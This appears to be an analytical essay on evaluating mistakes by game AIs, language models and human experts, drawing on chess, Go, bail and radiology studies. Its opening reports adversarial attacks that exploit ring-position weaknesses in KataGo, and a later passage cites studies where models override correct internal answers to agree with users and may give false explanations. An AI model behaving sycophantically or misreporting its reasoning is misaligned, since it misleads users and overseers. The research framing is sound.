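The defenses made KataGo harder to beat. Another new adversary won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. But the defense also weakened the nine-round network, which lost 66 percent of its games to the ordinary KataGo network it was developed from. Extra training on rings also didn't fix other weaknesses. An adversary that didn't use rings won 91 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit.

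Each defense worked well against adversaries that the network had already faced. Testing only against those would have suggested that the weakness was nearly gone. A newly trained adversary is a much harder test, but passing it would show only that the searches people had tried had failed to find a weakness.

Later work has to meet the same test. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer components in one network and reports a better defense against Wang's adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) develops the design further and reports stronger play in several games. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions. The improvement is also against an existing adversary, and earlier defenses had looked successful against existing adversaries too. KataGo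 added support for transformers in 2026, but the vision transformer's losses give little reason to expect that a new type of network will be enough.

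## What do a system's internal records add?

An amateur can see from the board that KataGo should have saved its ring of stones, but not why it didn't. Its search may never have examined the saving move, may have examined it and estimated its value wrongly, or may have estimated its value correctly and still chosen another move. An evaluator can often tell which happened from the policy, the value estimates and the number of search visits to each move.

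### Three chess positions

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) includes a table of Leela's figures for positions in which its policy preferred the wrong move. For two moves in each position, the table gives the policy's probability and the value network's estimate of White's chance of winning after that move, before any search.

| Position | White's move | Policy | Estimated chance of winning |
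|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame modeled on Nim | Pawn to a4, which loses | 50.4% | 18.4% |
| | Pawn to c4, which wins | 20.7% | 90.3% |
| Mate in two | Knight to f7 | 60.7% | 36.2% |
| | Queen to g8, which forces mate | 16.0% | 79.4% |
| Mate in five | Check on a5 | 35.9% | 64.5% |
| | Move to c2, which forces mate | 16.5% | 63.5% |

In Nim, players take counters from heaps, and the right move often depends on whether a count is odd or even. Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks have trouble learning such patterns, so they built a chess endgame that works the same way. Leela's policy gave more than half its probability to a losing pawn move, but the value network strongly favored the winning one, so the fault is in the policy. The search corrects it within a few visits, because the winning move has a far higher Q as soon as Leela has tried both. Leela would lose this endgame only if it played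 its policy's first choice without searching.

In the second position, a smothered mate, the queen sacrifice on g8 has to come before the knight move to f7. The policy rated the knight move higher, but the value network again rated the right move higher, and the search found the mate after examining 15 positions.

The third position comes from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela failed to find the mate even after searching more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis describe this as a blind spot, in which Leela misses critical moves entirely. But the policy ranked the move to c2 second, so the search probably tried it early. The value network rated the two moves almost equally, which suggests that Leela overlooked something later in the line.

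Zhou and Riis also call Leela's play in this position a blunder, which is reasonable if the standard is finding the forced mate. Under the strict definition, the check on a5 is a mistake only if it gives up the win. Leela's estimate of 64.5 percent can't establish whether it does.

### A search that looked in the wrong place

In 1987 the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed a chess puzzle to other players at a tournament in Brussels. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it before Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, succeeded. White begins with a knight check on f6 and, in a corrected version of the puzzle, forces mate in 15 moves.

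In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Leela the corrected version and let it search 60 million positions, but it didn't find the mate. Of those positions, 92.5 percent followed a knight capture on e3 and 7.4 percent followed the winning check. The policy had given the capture a probability of 15.8 percent and the check 7.4 percent.

Leela spent 7.4 percent of its search, about 4.4 million positions, on the winning move, but still gave White only a 4.9 percent chance of winning with it. Leela misjudged the move because it searched White's third move in the solution too little. That third move is a bishop check that lets Black capture a knight, although White is already behind in material. In the line Leela expected, White promoted a pawn at that point instead.

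Maharaj and colleagues then played the first move for Leela, which found the mate after searching another 5.5 million positions. That isn't much more than the 4.4 million it had already searched for that move. If the move's share of the search had stayed the same, Leela would have searched 5.5 million positions for it after about 74 million in total. This comparison is rough because the share changes as the search goes on, but it suggests that Leela could solve the puzzle and had mostly been searching other moves.

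The capture on e3 has the most visits, so Leela would normally play it. But Maharaj and colleagues list promoting a pawn to a rook as Leela's best move, and the capture isn't among its top five. They don't explain the difference. An evaluator needs to know which of these numbers determines the move before using them to diagnose a failure.

### A right move with a wrong estimate

A system's move can be correct even when its value estimate is wrong. The tic-tac-toe agents in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* sometimes predicted a loss even when their policy picked a winning move. This can happen because the usual training method trains the policy to match search results and the value estimate to match game results, but never compares the policy with the value estimate.

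To measure the disagreement, the paper works out which moves the agent would choose from its value estimates alone. If v is the estimate for the position after a move, the move gets a probability q proportional to e to the power of v. The misalignment is the sum, over all legal moves, of

p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the policy gives the move. Suppose there are two legal moves, one winning and one losing, and the policy is certain of the winning one. If the value estimates are also right, at 1 and −1, q is 0.88 for the winning move and the misalignment is 0.13. If the estimates are the wrong way around, q is 0.12 and the misalignment is 2.13.

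Misalignment can be high even when the policy and all the value estimates are perfect. With one winning move and nine losing ones, it is 0.80 because q is spread over so many moves. This may partly explain why, in the paper, agents trained from random positions had higher misalignment than ordinary agents, even though their value estimates were much more accurate. The paper's own explanation, that accuracy and agreement are different, is also true.

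A winning move is correct under the strict definition, whatever the agent's value estimate. To tell whether the agent was lucky, we have to look at its other choices. If five of the seven legal moves win, an agent that chose at random would succeed 71 percent of the time. But if the policy regularly finds the only winning move in positions of the same kind, its success isn't luck, even if the value estimate is wrong every time. The bad estimate is a separate error, and the agent could lose a game because of it if, for example, it used the estimate to decide when to resign.

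Another way to test whether a good move was luck is to see whether the system can follow it up. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, had 12 language models play 119 Chinese chess endgames against a strong engine. Each endgame started from a position where the model's side could force checkmate. When the models could see the board throughout, they began with the engine's preferred move in 26.1 percent of games. Random legal moves would have matched it in 3.3 percent, so the models were not just guessing. But they won only 13.9 percent of the games they began with that move, and in most of the others they could not carry out the attack it started.

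### Inside the network

A policy outputs a list of probabilities, but researchers can also examine the calculations that produce it. Leela's network processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied these numbers in about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy solved and a weaker network did not.

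Researchers changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed board. Then they copied the network's numbers for one square into its calculation for the original board. If this made the right move much less likely, the original numbers for that square had held information that the policy needed.

One of the most important squares was where the player's next move after the opponent's reply would land. Copying the numbers for that square in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. For squares with no special role in the puzzle, the largest effect would have lowered it only to about 37 percent. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple program to read that next move from the network's numbers, with 92 percent accuracy.

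The network therefore seems to do some looking ahead, at least in difficult puzzles, even though the policy doesn't search. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position. In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varied greatly with the position.

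Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the policy got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied those puzzles by working out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. The network still showed the same signs of looking ahead in these puzzles, and in 97.0 percent of them its value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the policy preferred.

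The forgotten moves were mostly checks and captures, often involving a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent of cases, the policy replaced them with quiet moves. The last few layers increasingly favored safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

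The earlier layers play weakly. Stopping three-quarters of the way through the network gives a rating of about 1,100, compared with about 2,270 for the full policy. Even a weak policy that favors checks and captures will often pick the right move in puzzles where most of the answers are checks and captures, so a correct move from an earlier layer doesn't show that the network solved the puzzle and then discarded the answer.

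The evidence of looking ahead makes chance a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule it out. Sandmann and colleagues cut one connection that carries information about the later move back to the first. In puzzles where the network showed signs of looking ahead and its second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first, the right move then fell from first place only 29.9 percent of the time. The adjustment for safety also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so it did more than recover answers the network had already found.

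Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the policy was failing at the task it was trained on or only at solving puzzles. Leela's policy is trained to predict how a search will distribute its visits. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 percent of the visits, so the policy was wrong by the standard of its own training. These positions probably never came up in training, but the training procedure gives a target for any position, so we can tell what it would have rewarded.

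### Reasons in words

Language models can describe their reasons, which seems to make their mistakes much easier to diagnose. In one of Chai and colleagues' endgames, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved a rook to e8 and wrote that this gave check. The move did not give check, and Black replied with checkmate.

We can infer from the solution Chai and colleagues give that the rook move lost the game, though they don't say so. The model could instead have sacrificed the rook on f8 and given checkmate on its next move. By allowing checkmate, it turned a win into a loss.

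The false statement would explain the mistake. If the rook had given check, Black could not have played the mating move unless that move also answered the check. The model may also have been relying on an earlier position, since the Black king had been on e7, right next to the rook's new square, until it moved away one turn before. The software that ran the games did not help, because a bug made it report that no move gave check, even when one did.

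But DeepSeek may have chosen the move for some other reason and only described it as a check. People also misreport their own behavior, like the cricket batsmen who were wrong about where they looked. Chai and colleagues warn that their sample games are not evidence of the models' internal reasoning.

There is some evidence that a language model's answer can differ from the one it computed internally. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study and a 2026 study in which researchers could read the correct answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers overrode it. False examples in the prompt caused this in the 2024 study, and a tendency to agree with the user caused it in the 2026 study. Neither study was about explanations, but a model in this situation could give a plausible reason for its wrong answer without mentioning what had caused it.

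The game logs also show that models don't always play the move they have just analyzed. Chai and colleagues let the models try out a line of moves on a copy of the board before choosing. After testing a line, a model played the line's first move on 1,447 turns and a different move on 774. Some of these changes were probably sensible responses to what the test revealed. Even so, an evaluator who uses the last analysis in the log to explain a move will sometimes be using an analysis of a move the model didn't play.

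A better test is to correct the stated belief and see whether the choice changes. An evaluator could return DeepSeek to the same position, tell it that the rook move doesn't give check, and ask it to choose again several times. If it still usually played the move, the false belief was probably not the reason. Jenner and colleagues did something similar when they changed the numbers for one square and observed how the policy responded.

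DeepSeek's move would be a mistake whatever this test found, because it gave up a forced win.

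## How reliable are people who judge expert and machine errors?

The forced win proves that DeepSeek's rook move was a mistake, but most choices have no such proof. A person has to judge them, usually after learning the outcome, and knowing the outcome tends to change the judgment even when it shouldn't.

### The same decision with a different result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

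Each student rated this decision twice, with other cases in between. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, the students rated the success higher 44.3 percent of the time and the failure higher 9.3 percent of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the same bias.

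Students might take a patient's death as a sign that the physician operates badly. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told another 29 students that the physician only gives advice and that hospital staff carry out the procedure. They used decision ratings only from students who said the outcome shouldn't matter, and these students still rated decisions with good outcomes higher, though by only 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30.

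The bias was larger for gambles. Forty students used the same 60-point scale to rate a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300 on a fair roulette wheel.

| His choice | Result | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He wins $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He wins nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

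The gamble is worth $240 on average, so a sensible person could choose either option. The wheel's result is no evidence of how well he thought. In the last two rows he receives the same $200, but the students marked him down for missing a prize he had decided not to try for.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation test with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The ratings for success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64.

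Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. If we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result may suggest that they could have seen the risk. We can also learn the odds from a series of results. AlphaGo's wins in hundreds of games are therefore good evidence that it usually chooses well, but a single win is weak evidence about any particular move in that game.

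Chagnon's *Flesh, Blood, and Ego* describes AlphaGo's fifth game against Lee Sedol, in which analysts agreed that AlphaGo had made multiple errors and some of the audience laughed. AlphaGo eventually won, and the article treats the win as a rebuttal to the analysts and the audience, but the win doesn't resolve Fan Hui's doubts about move 58.

A judge who ignores the outcome can still misjudge the decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5 percent chance of having cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20 percent. An X-ray detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of healthy patients. Of 1,000 such women, 40 with cancer and 190 without it would test positive, so a positive result would raise the chance of cancer to only 17 percent. That is too low to justify treatment, and the X-ray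 has costs and dangers of its own.

| Physician's decision | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the test | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Doesn't order the test | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The outcome changed the average rating by 6 to 8 points, but the 41 students preferred the pointless test by about 19 points, perhaps because they expect a careful doctor to investigate. Hiding the outcome would have removed only the smaller error.

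### What seems obvious afterward

Unlike outcome bias, which affects how good a decision seems, hindsight bias affects how predictable the result seems. This matters when a judge asks whether someone should have seen the result coming. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Each of four other groups did the same after reading that a particular outcome had happened, but only one of these groups was given the true outcome.

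| Outcome | Estimate without a reported outcome | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students told of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11.

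In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than uninformed students did. When others who knew the outcome had to guess what uninformed students had answered, the difference was 8.7 points. These students could hardly set aside what they knew, and people asked whether an expert "should have known" face much the same task.

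FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the second experiment. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found a difference of only 0.12 among 431 Brazilians. The other failure comes from a very similar study and may use the same data. Because researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, these failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in this experiment than on whether it exists.

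Someone who replays AlphaGo's loss to Lee knows that a collapse is coming and can easily find signs of it in moves that looked ordinary at the time. An engine that is given only the position doesn't have this problem, but the person who selects the moves for it to judge may pick them because the program lost. It is fairer to give the judge positions from both wins and losses, without the results or the players' names, and to record the verdicts before revealing that information.

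### "Human error" as a verdict

*Perspectives on Human Error*, by David Woods and Richard Cook, who study accidents in complex systems, describes an early case of this problem. In 1796 the British astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations didn't match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic causes for such differences. Maskelyne had concluded from a disagreement that his assistant was at fault, much as the commentators did with move 37.

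*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) treats "human error" as a judgment that people make after an event. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues warning that knowledge of the outcome "makes the correct choice seem crystal clear". The reviewer no longer sees the competing demands and doubts that the person faced. On this view, investigators apply the label "human error" once they have decided where to stop explaining an accident, and the label itself doesn't explain it.

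Whether an action is labeled an error can depend greatly on who judges it. *The Emperor's New Clothes*, a 2001 paper by Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti, describes a study in which psychologists and air traffic controllers watched the same controllers at work and noted every error they saw. Both groups had trained in the same classification of errors, but they recorded very different numbers and had only a few errors in common. In interviews afterward, the controllers who had been observed said that many of the supposed errors were normal practice or deliberate ways of managing the traffic.

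*The Investigation of Human Error in ATM Simulation* (Isaac, Duchenne and colleagues, 2002) helps to explain the disagreement. The report, which Amalberti co-wrote for the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol, defines an error as an "action (or inaction) that potentially or actually results in negative system effects". Almost any action could have a bad effect, so observers have to use their own judgment. The report adds that observers tend to overlook errors that a controller quickly corrects, and that they need a controller's expertise to notice strategic errors.

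An air traffic controller might hand an aircraft over to a colleague earlier than the procedure requires because he expects a rush of traffic in ten minutes. An observer who doesn't know about the rush sees only that he broke the procedure. Dreyfus's account of skilled coping raises the same difficulty, since an expert may respond to features of the situation that the procedure leaves out. Eurocontrol's later method, set out in a companion toolkit to *The Investigation of Human Error in ATM Simulation*, therefore follows the observation with a debriefing of the observers and an interview.

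The interview isn't fully reliable either, because a controller has an obvious motive to describe a lapse as a strategy. Isaac and colleagues note that error is an extremely sensitive topic for most professionals. They also estimate, very roughly, that only one error in a thousand has adverse consequences. A shortcut that investigators condemn after an accident may therefore have passed without comment on hundreds of ordinary days. If so, the investigators would probably not have objected to it beforehand. The shortcut may still have been unsound, because a practice that kills someone once in a thousand uses is terrible even though it nearly always works.

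Colleagues also judge errors by what they suggest about a person's character. The sociologist Charles Bosk found that senior surgeons forgave technical errors by conscientious juniors, though they remembered them, and pushed out juniors who neglected their obligations. *Are Errors in Air Traffic Control Socially Constructed* (Barraz, 2009), a master's thesis, reports a similar pattern among controllers but acknowledges that its research question was slightly biased toward that answer. Teams have good reason to care whom they can trust, but this means that the harshness of colleagues' reactions reflects their trust in the person more than the danger of the error.

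### Plain mistakes

*State of science evolving perspectives on human error* reviews how many safety researchers have moved over the past two decades from an "old view" of human error to a "new view". The new view has critics, including Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*. It would go too far if it implied that a mistake exists only once somebody has called it one, even if it helps prevent accidents.

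Some chess mistakes are clear even without knowing the result of the game. Gobet (2018), in *Errare humanum est*, describes a 1956 game in which the future world champion Tigran Petrosian was winning but didn't see that his opponent could take his queen. He resigned as soon as it happened. In a match against the program Deep Fritz, the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik didn't see that the program could checkmate him on the next move. In both games, a beginner could point to the threat on the board.

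Gobet also distinguishes whether an error occurred from why it occurred. He says that chess writers usually explain errors through introspection and hindsight, but that "the described errors are real." We can be sure that Petrosian made a mistake without knowing whether he was tired, overconfident or so deep in calculation that he forgot about his queen. Similarly, if a controller means to clear one aircraft to descend but gives the instruction to another with a similar call sign, he has made a mistake even if nobody is hurt, and he would say so as soon as he heard the recording.

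Most of the departures from procedure that observers dispute involve a trade-off, and the verdict depends on how much weight the judge gives each side. Gobet gives an example from his own play. In a lost position against the grandmaster Lubomir Ftacnik, he thought it was rational to let both players run short of time, because a time scramble was his only practical chance. Ftacnik then overlooked a checkmate in two moves. A coach who always tells pupils to avoid time trouble would call this poor clock management, but it was probably Gobet's best way to avoid losing. Gobet adds that such analysis is easy with hindsight.

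### When to trust a judge's intuition

An experienced judge often feels immediately that a choice is wrong, even without knowing the outcome. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

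Kahneman and Klein wrote about people who make decisions, but the conditions they set out apply equally to people who judge those decisions. A judge needs to have found out, many times, whether their earlier verdicts were right.

| Judge | Are the cases regular? | Feedback on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| A Go professional assessing a familiar opening move | Yes | Slow, through many games and colleagues' analysis |
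| A Go professional assessing a program's atypical move in 2016 | Yes, but unlike those the judge has seen | Almost none |
| A Go professional with a strong engine today | Yes | Within seconds, and usually right |
| An investigator assessing a rare kind of accident | Much less | Rare, since nobody can replay the accident |

The commentators on move 37 were excellent players, and Go is a highly regular environment. But their experience came from human games, so they had received little feedback on moves that humans don't play. Professionals who have spent years checking positions with an engine should now be better judges of such moves, though they may also have learned to misjudge the same positions the engine does.

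We can apply the same conditions to the program. A network trained by self-play gets feedback from millions of games with fixed rules, so its immediate preference is worth taking seriously in the kinds of position that came up in training. It got little useful feedback on positions with large rings of stones, so an amateur who can count liberties is a better judge of those.

Strong programs have led some people to rate human judgment too low. In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Gavin considers AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Its network's most probable move matched the professional's move in only about half of positions. Gavin concludes that the best human players make suboptimal moves at least half the time, and that experts in less orderly fields probably do no better.

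This argument treats every disagreement with a stronger player as a mistake. By the same reasoning, KataGo would be a poor player too, since its policy and its search often choose different moves. Many disagreements are probably between moves of nearly equal value, so we can't use the rate of disagreement to count professionals' mistakes.

### When custom decides

Go professionals misjudged some moves for generations. A player often claims a corner by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and secure a small territory, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing the center in return. Teachers used to warn against invading early, because the wall seemed worth more than the corner while most of the board was still empty.

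Around New Year 2017, a new version of AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all. It sometimes invaded at the 3-3 point within the first few moves. Professionals soon copied the idea, and it is now a normal opening choice.

The old verdict survived partly because professionals who believed that early invasions were bad rarely played them, so they had few games that could have shown otherwise. Kahneman and Klein's second condition therefore failed for this move, even though these players had decades of practice in a perfectly regular game. Programs that learn by self-play can preserve a wrong evaluation in the same way.

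The professionals may also have been judging a different sequence of moves. After the early invasion, the invader traditionally made an exchange on the second line that secured the corner but strengthened the opponent's wall. AlphaGo often left out this exchange and played elsewhere. The invasion may have been a poor choice for someone who planned to make the exchange. To test an unfamiliar move fairly, a judge has to consider its best continuation, which may be equally unfamiliar.

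Professionals can also change their customs too readily. When they copy a move from a strong program, it becomes accepted before most of them understand it, and the program may be wrong. Backgammon players gave up slotting with an opening 2-1 after TD-Gammon's analysis, but later programs led them to take it up again.

### Reading depth into a bug

Kasparov's team made the opposite mistake in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, the computer was losing and made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. Kasparov won almost immediately. That night his team looked for a reason and found that a more natural move would have lost too. They concluded that Deep Blue must have calculated a forced checkmate twenty or more moves ahead and chosen another way to lose.

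The statistician Nate Silver gives a simpler explanation in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told him that a bug had prevented the program from choosing a move, so it had played one at random. The builders fixed the bug before the next game.

This account is more than the legend that Wei mentions, because it comes from Campbell, who worked on the machine. But it supports only the claim that a bug produced the move. Silver also suggests that the move helped convince Kasparov of Deep Blue's powers and so contributed to his defeat, which is much harder to establish. Kasparov complained mainly about the second game, in which Deep Blue declined to win material and played a quiet move that he thought only a human would find.

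Deep Blue, which was not a learned system, had an instruction to move at random when its calculation failed. A Go network has no such instruction, but learned networks still depend on ordinary software to pass them the position and carry out their choices. That software can have bugs, as it did in Chai and colleagues' Chinese chess tests, so an evaluator trying to explain a baffling move should rule out such faults before looking for a plan.

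Kasparov's team's reasoning would have been sensible if they had been able to check it. A computer that could calculate twenty moves ahead might well pass over the natural move, but so might one that chose at random, and the team couldn't tell from the board which had happened. The program's logs could have shown whether the move came from calculation, but the team didn't have them. Deep Blue's position was probably lost whatever it played, so the random move may not have been a mistake by the strict definition.

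## How far do these methods carry over to decisions outside games?

Anyone can examine Deep Blue's rook move by setting up the position, trying the alternatives and seeing where they lead. Chess allows this because it has fixed rules, an aim both players accept, a result at the end of every game and positions that anyone can replay. Most decisions outside games lack at least one of these. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what the defendant would have done if released, radiologists disagree about what a scan shows, and nobody can rerun an election to test a forecast.

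### Bail: a result that nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant outright before trial or set bail, and many defendants who can't pay it stay in jail. The court knows if a released defendant misses his court date, but a jailed defendant has no opportunity to miss his. The records can therefore show that a release turned out badly but not that a detention was unnecessary.

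Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select the cases in which anyone learns the outcome, or label. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. If the algorithm would have released a man whom the judge jailed, the records don't show which was right. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem arises in many fields where decisions screen people in or out. For example, a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan.

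*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) shows how many outcomes can be missing. Judges released 69 percent of defendants outright, and 15 percent of these missed court. They set bail for the other 31 percent. Of that group, 45 percent eventually got out, and 9 percent (about one in five of those who got out) missed court. The rest, about 17 percent of all defendants, stayed in jail. Overall, 13 percent of defendants missed court. If the jailed defendants had also been released, the figure could have been anywhere from 13 percent, if all of them had appeared, to 30 percent, if none had.

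An evaluator could narrow this range by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But the judge saw the defendants in person and may have jailed them for reasons missing from the records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

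Differences between judges can provide better evidence. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 80. An evaluator can take the lenient judge's 90, use an algorithm to pick out the ten with the highest predicted risk, and count how many of the other 80 missed court. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the lenient judge and the algorithm together chose better than the strict judge. This doesn't show whether the strict judge was wrong to jail any particular defendant, and it provides no evidence about the ten whom even the lenient judge jailed.

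Newer statistical methods have similar aims. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses one set of these methods and explains that the problem keeps returning because the data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

### Disagreement about the aim

Complete records would not settle every bail decision, because people want different things from bail. Two judges can agree on how likely a defendant is to reoffend and still disagree about whether to grant bail. *Judging facts, judging norms* separates factual predictions like this one from the normative judgments that courts base on them.

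Suppose two judges each think a defendant has a 15 percent chance of missing court. The first considers a missed court date four times as bad as jailing someone who would have appeared, so she favors jail only if the risk is above 20 percent, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The second considers it nine times as bad, which lowers the threshold to 10 percent. The first judge releases the defendant and the second jails him, and no data on court appearances would show that either was mistaken.

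People agree more widely on the aim of medicine, the patient's health, but an evaluator can still count errors that have little effect on it. Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, studied slides of colon tissue that an AI screening program had wrongly called normal. They could assess the full consequences for 129 patients. The errors would have made no difference to care in 88.4 percent of these cases and would have caused major harm in one. When an error would have made no difference, it was often because another sample from the same patient revealed the disease or because the missed growth was low-risk and needed no further treatment.

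All of these errors matter if the goal is to classify every slide correctly, but most don't matter if the goal is to give patients the right treatment, much as slack moves don't matter to a Go player who only wants to win.

### Medical scans: an answer key written by experts

An AI program's error rate in medical imaging usually measures how often it disagrees with a reference answer, which often comes from a radiologist. If the program correctly flags something the radiologist missed, that counts as a false alarm.

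In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial program on 1,534 heart scans to look for blood clots in the lungs. The program flagged 27 scans, but a text-search tool found clots mentioned in the original reports for only ten of them. The other 17 looked like false alarms. An experienced radiologist and a trainee then reread those 17 scans without knowing the original findings or the program's results. They found clots in 12 and judged only five to be false alarms.

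In two of the 12, the original report had mentioned the clot but the text-search tool had missed it. The radiologists had missed the other ten, all in the smaller arteries. Counting all 12 as correct raised the share of the program's flags that were correct from 37 to 81 percent. But nobody reread the scans in which neither the program nor the report had identified a clot, so any clots missed by both remain uncounted.

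*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) reports a very different result. A program for finding and measuring lung nodules, small spots that can be cancerous, disagreed with the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans. A specialist who could see both answers sided with the report in all but two of those disagreements.

| Disputed cases | Upheld as the program's errors | Earlier answers the reviewers could see |
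|---|---|---|
| Lung clots (Brin and colleagues) | 5 of 17 (29%) | None |
| Colon slides (Evans and colleagues) | 208 of 218 (95%) | The original diagnosis |
| Lung nodules (Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues) | 544 of 546 (99.6%) | The report and the program's output |

Reviewers who saw the earlier answers upheld far more errors, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference was due to blinding. The programs performed different tasks, and the radiologists who wrote the nodule reports had already seen the program's output and could reject it. A fair test would give the same cases to blinded and unblinded reviewers.

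Later events can provide a check on the reviewers themselves. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at five English hospital trusts, where expert reviewers examined X-rays on which a program and the original report disagreed about at least one finding. The reviewers rejected 5,783 of the program's nodule flags, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 150 of these cases, or 2.6 percent, compared with 0.7 percent of cases where the program and the reviewers agreed that there was no nodule. The rejected flags therefore seem to have carried some information about who had cancer. This doesn't prove that the reviewers misread the X-rays, because the cancer may have been somewhere other than the flagged spot.

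Experts can't agree on an answer for some images. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis without seeing the labels from the public collection. In that collection, 25 knees were labeled healthy and 25 diseased, but the panel put 23 of the 50 in the doubtful grade in between. Before discussing the images, the three agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

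The panel also relabeled five knees from healthy to diseased. If a program classified one of those five as diseased, its answer would be a false alarm under the public labels, although the panel would agree with it. The panel may grade more severely than the people who labeled the collection, so it isn't necessarily right. For the 23 doubtful knees, recording that the experts could not decide is more accurate than calling either answer a mistake.

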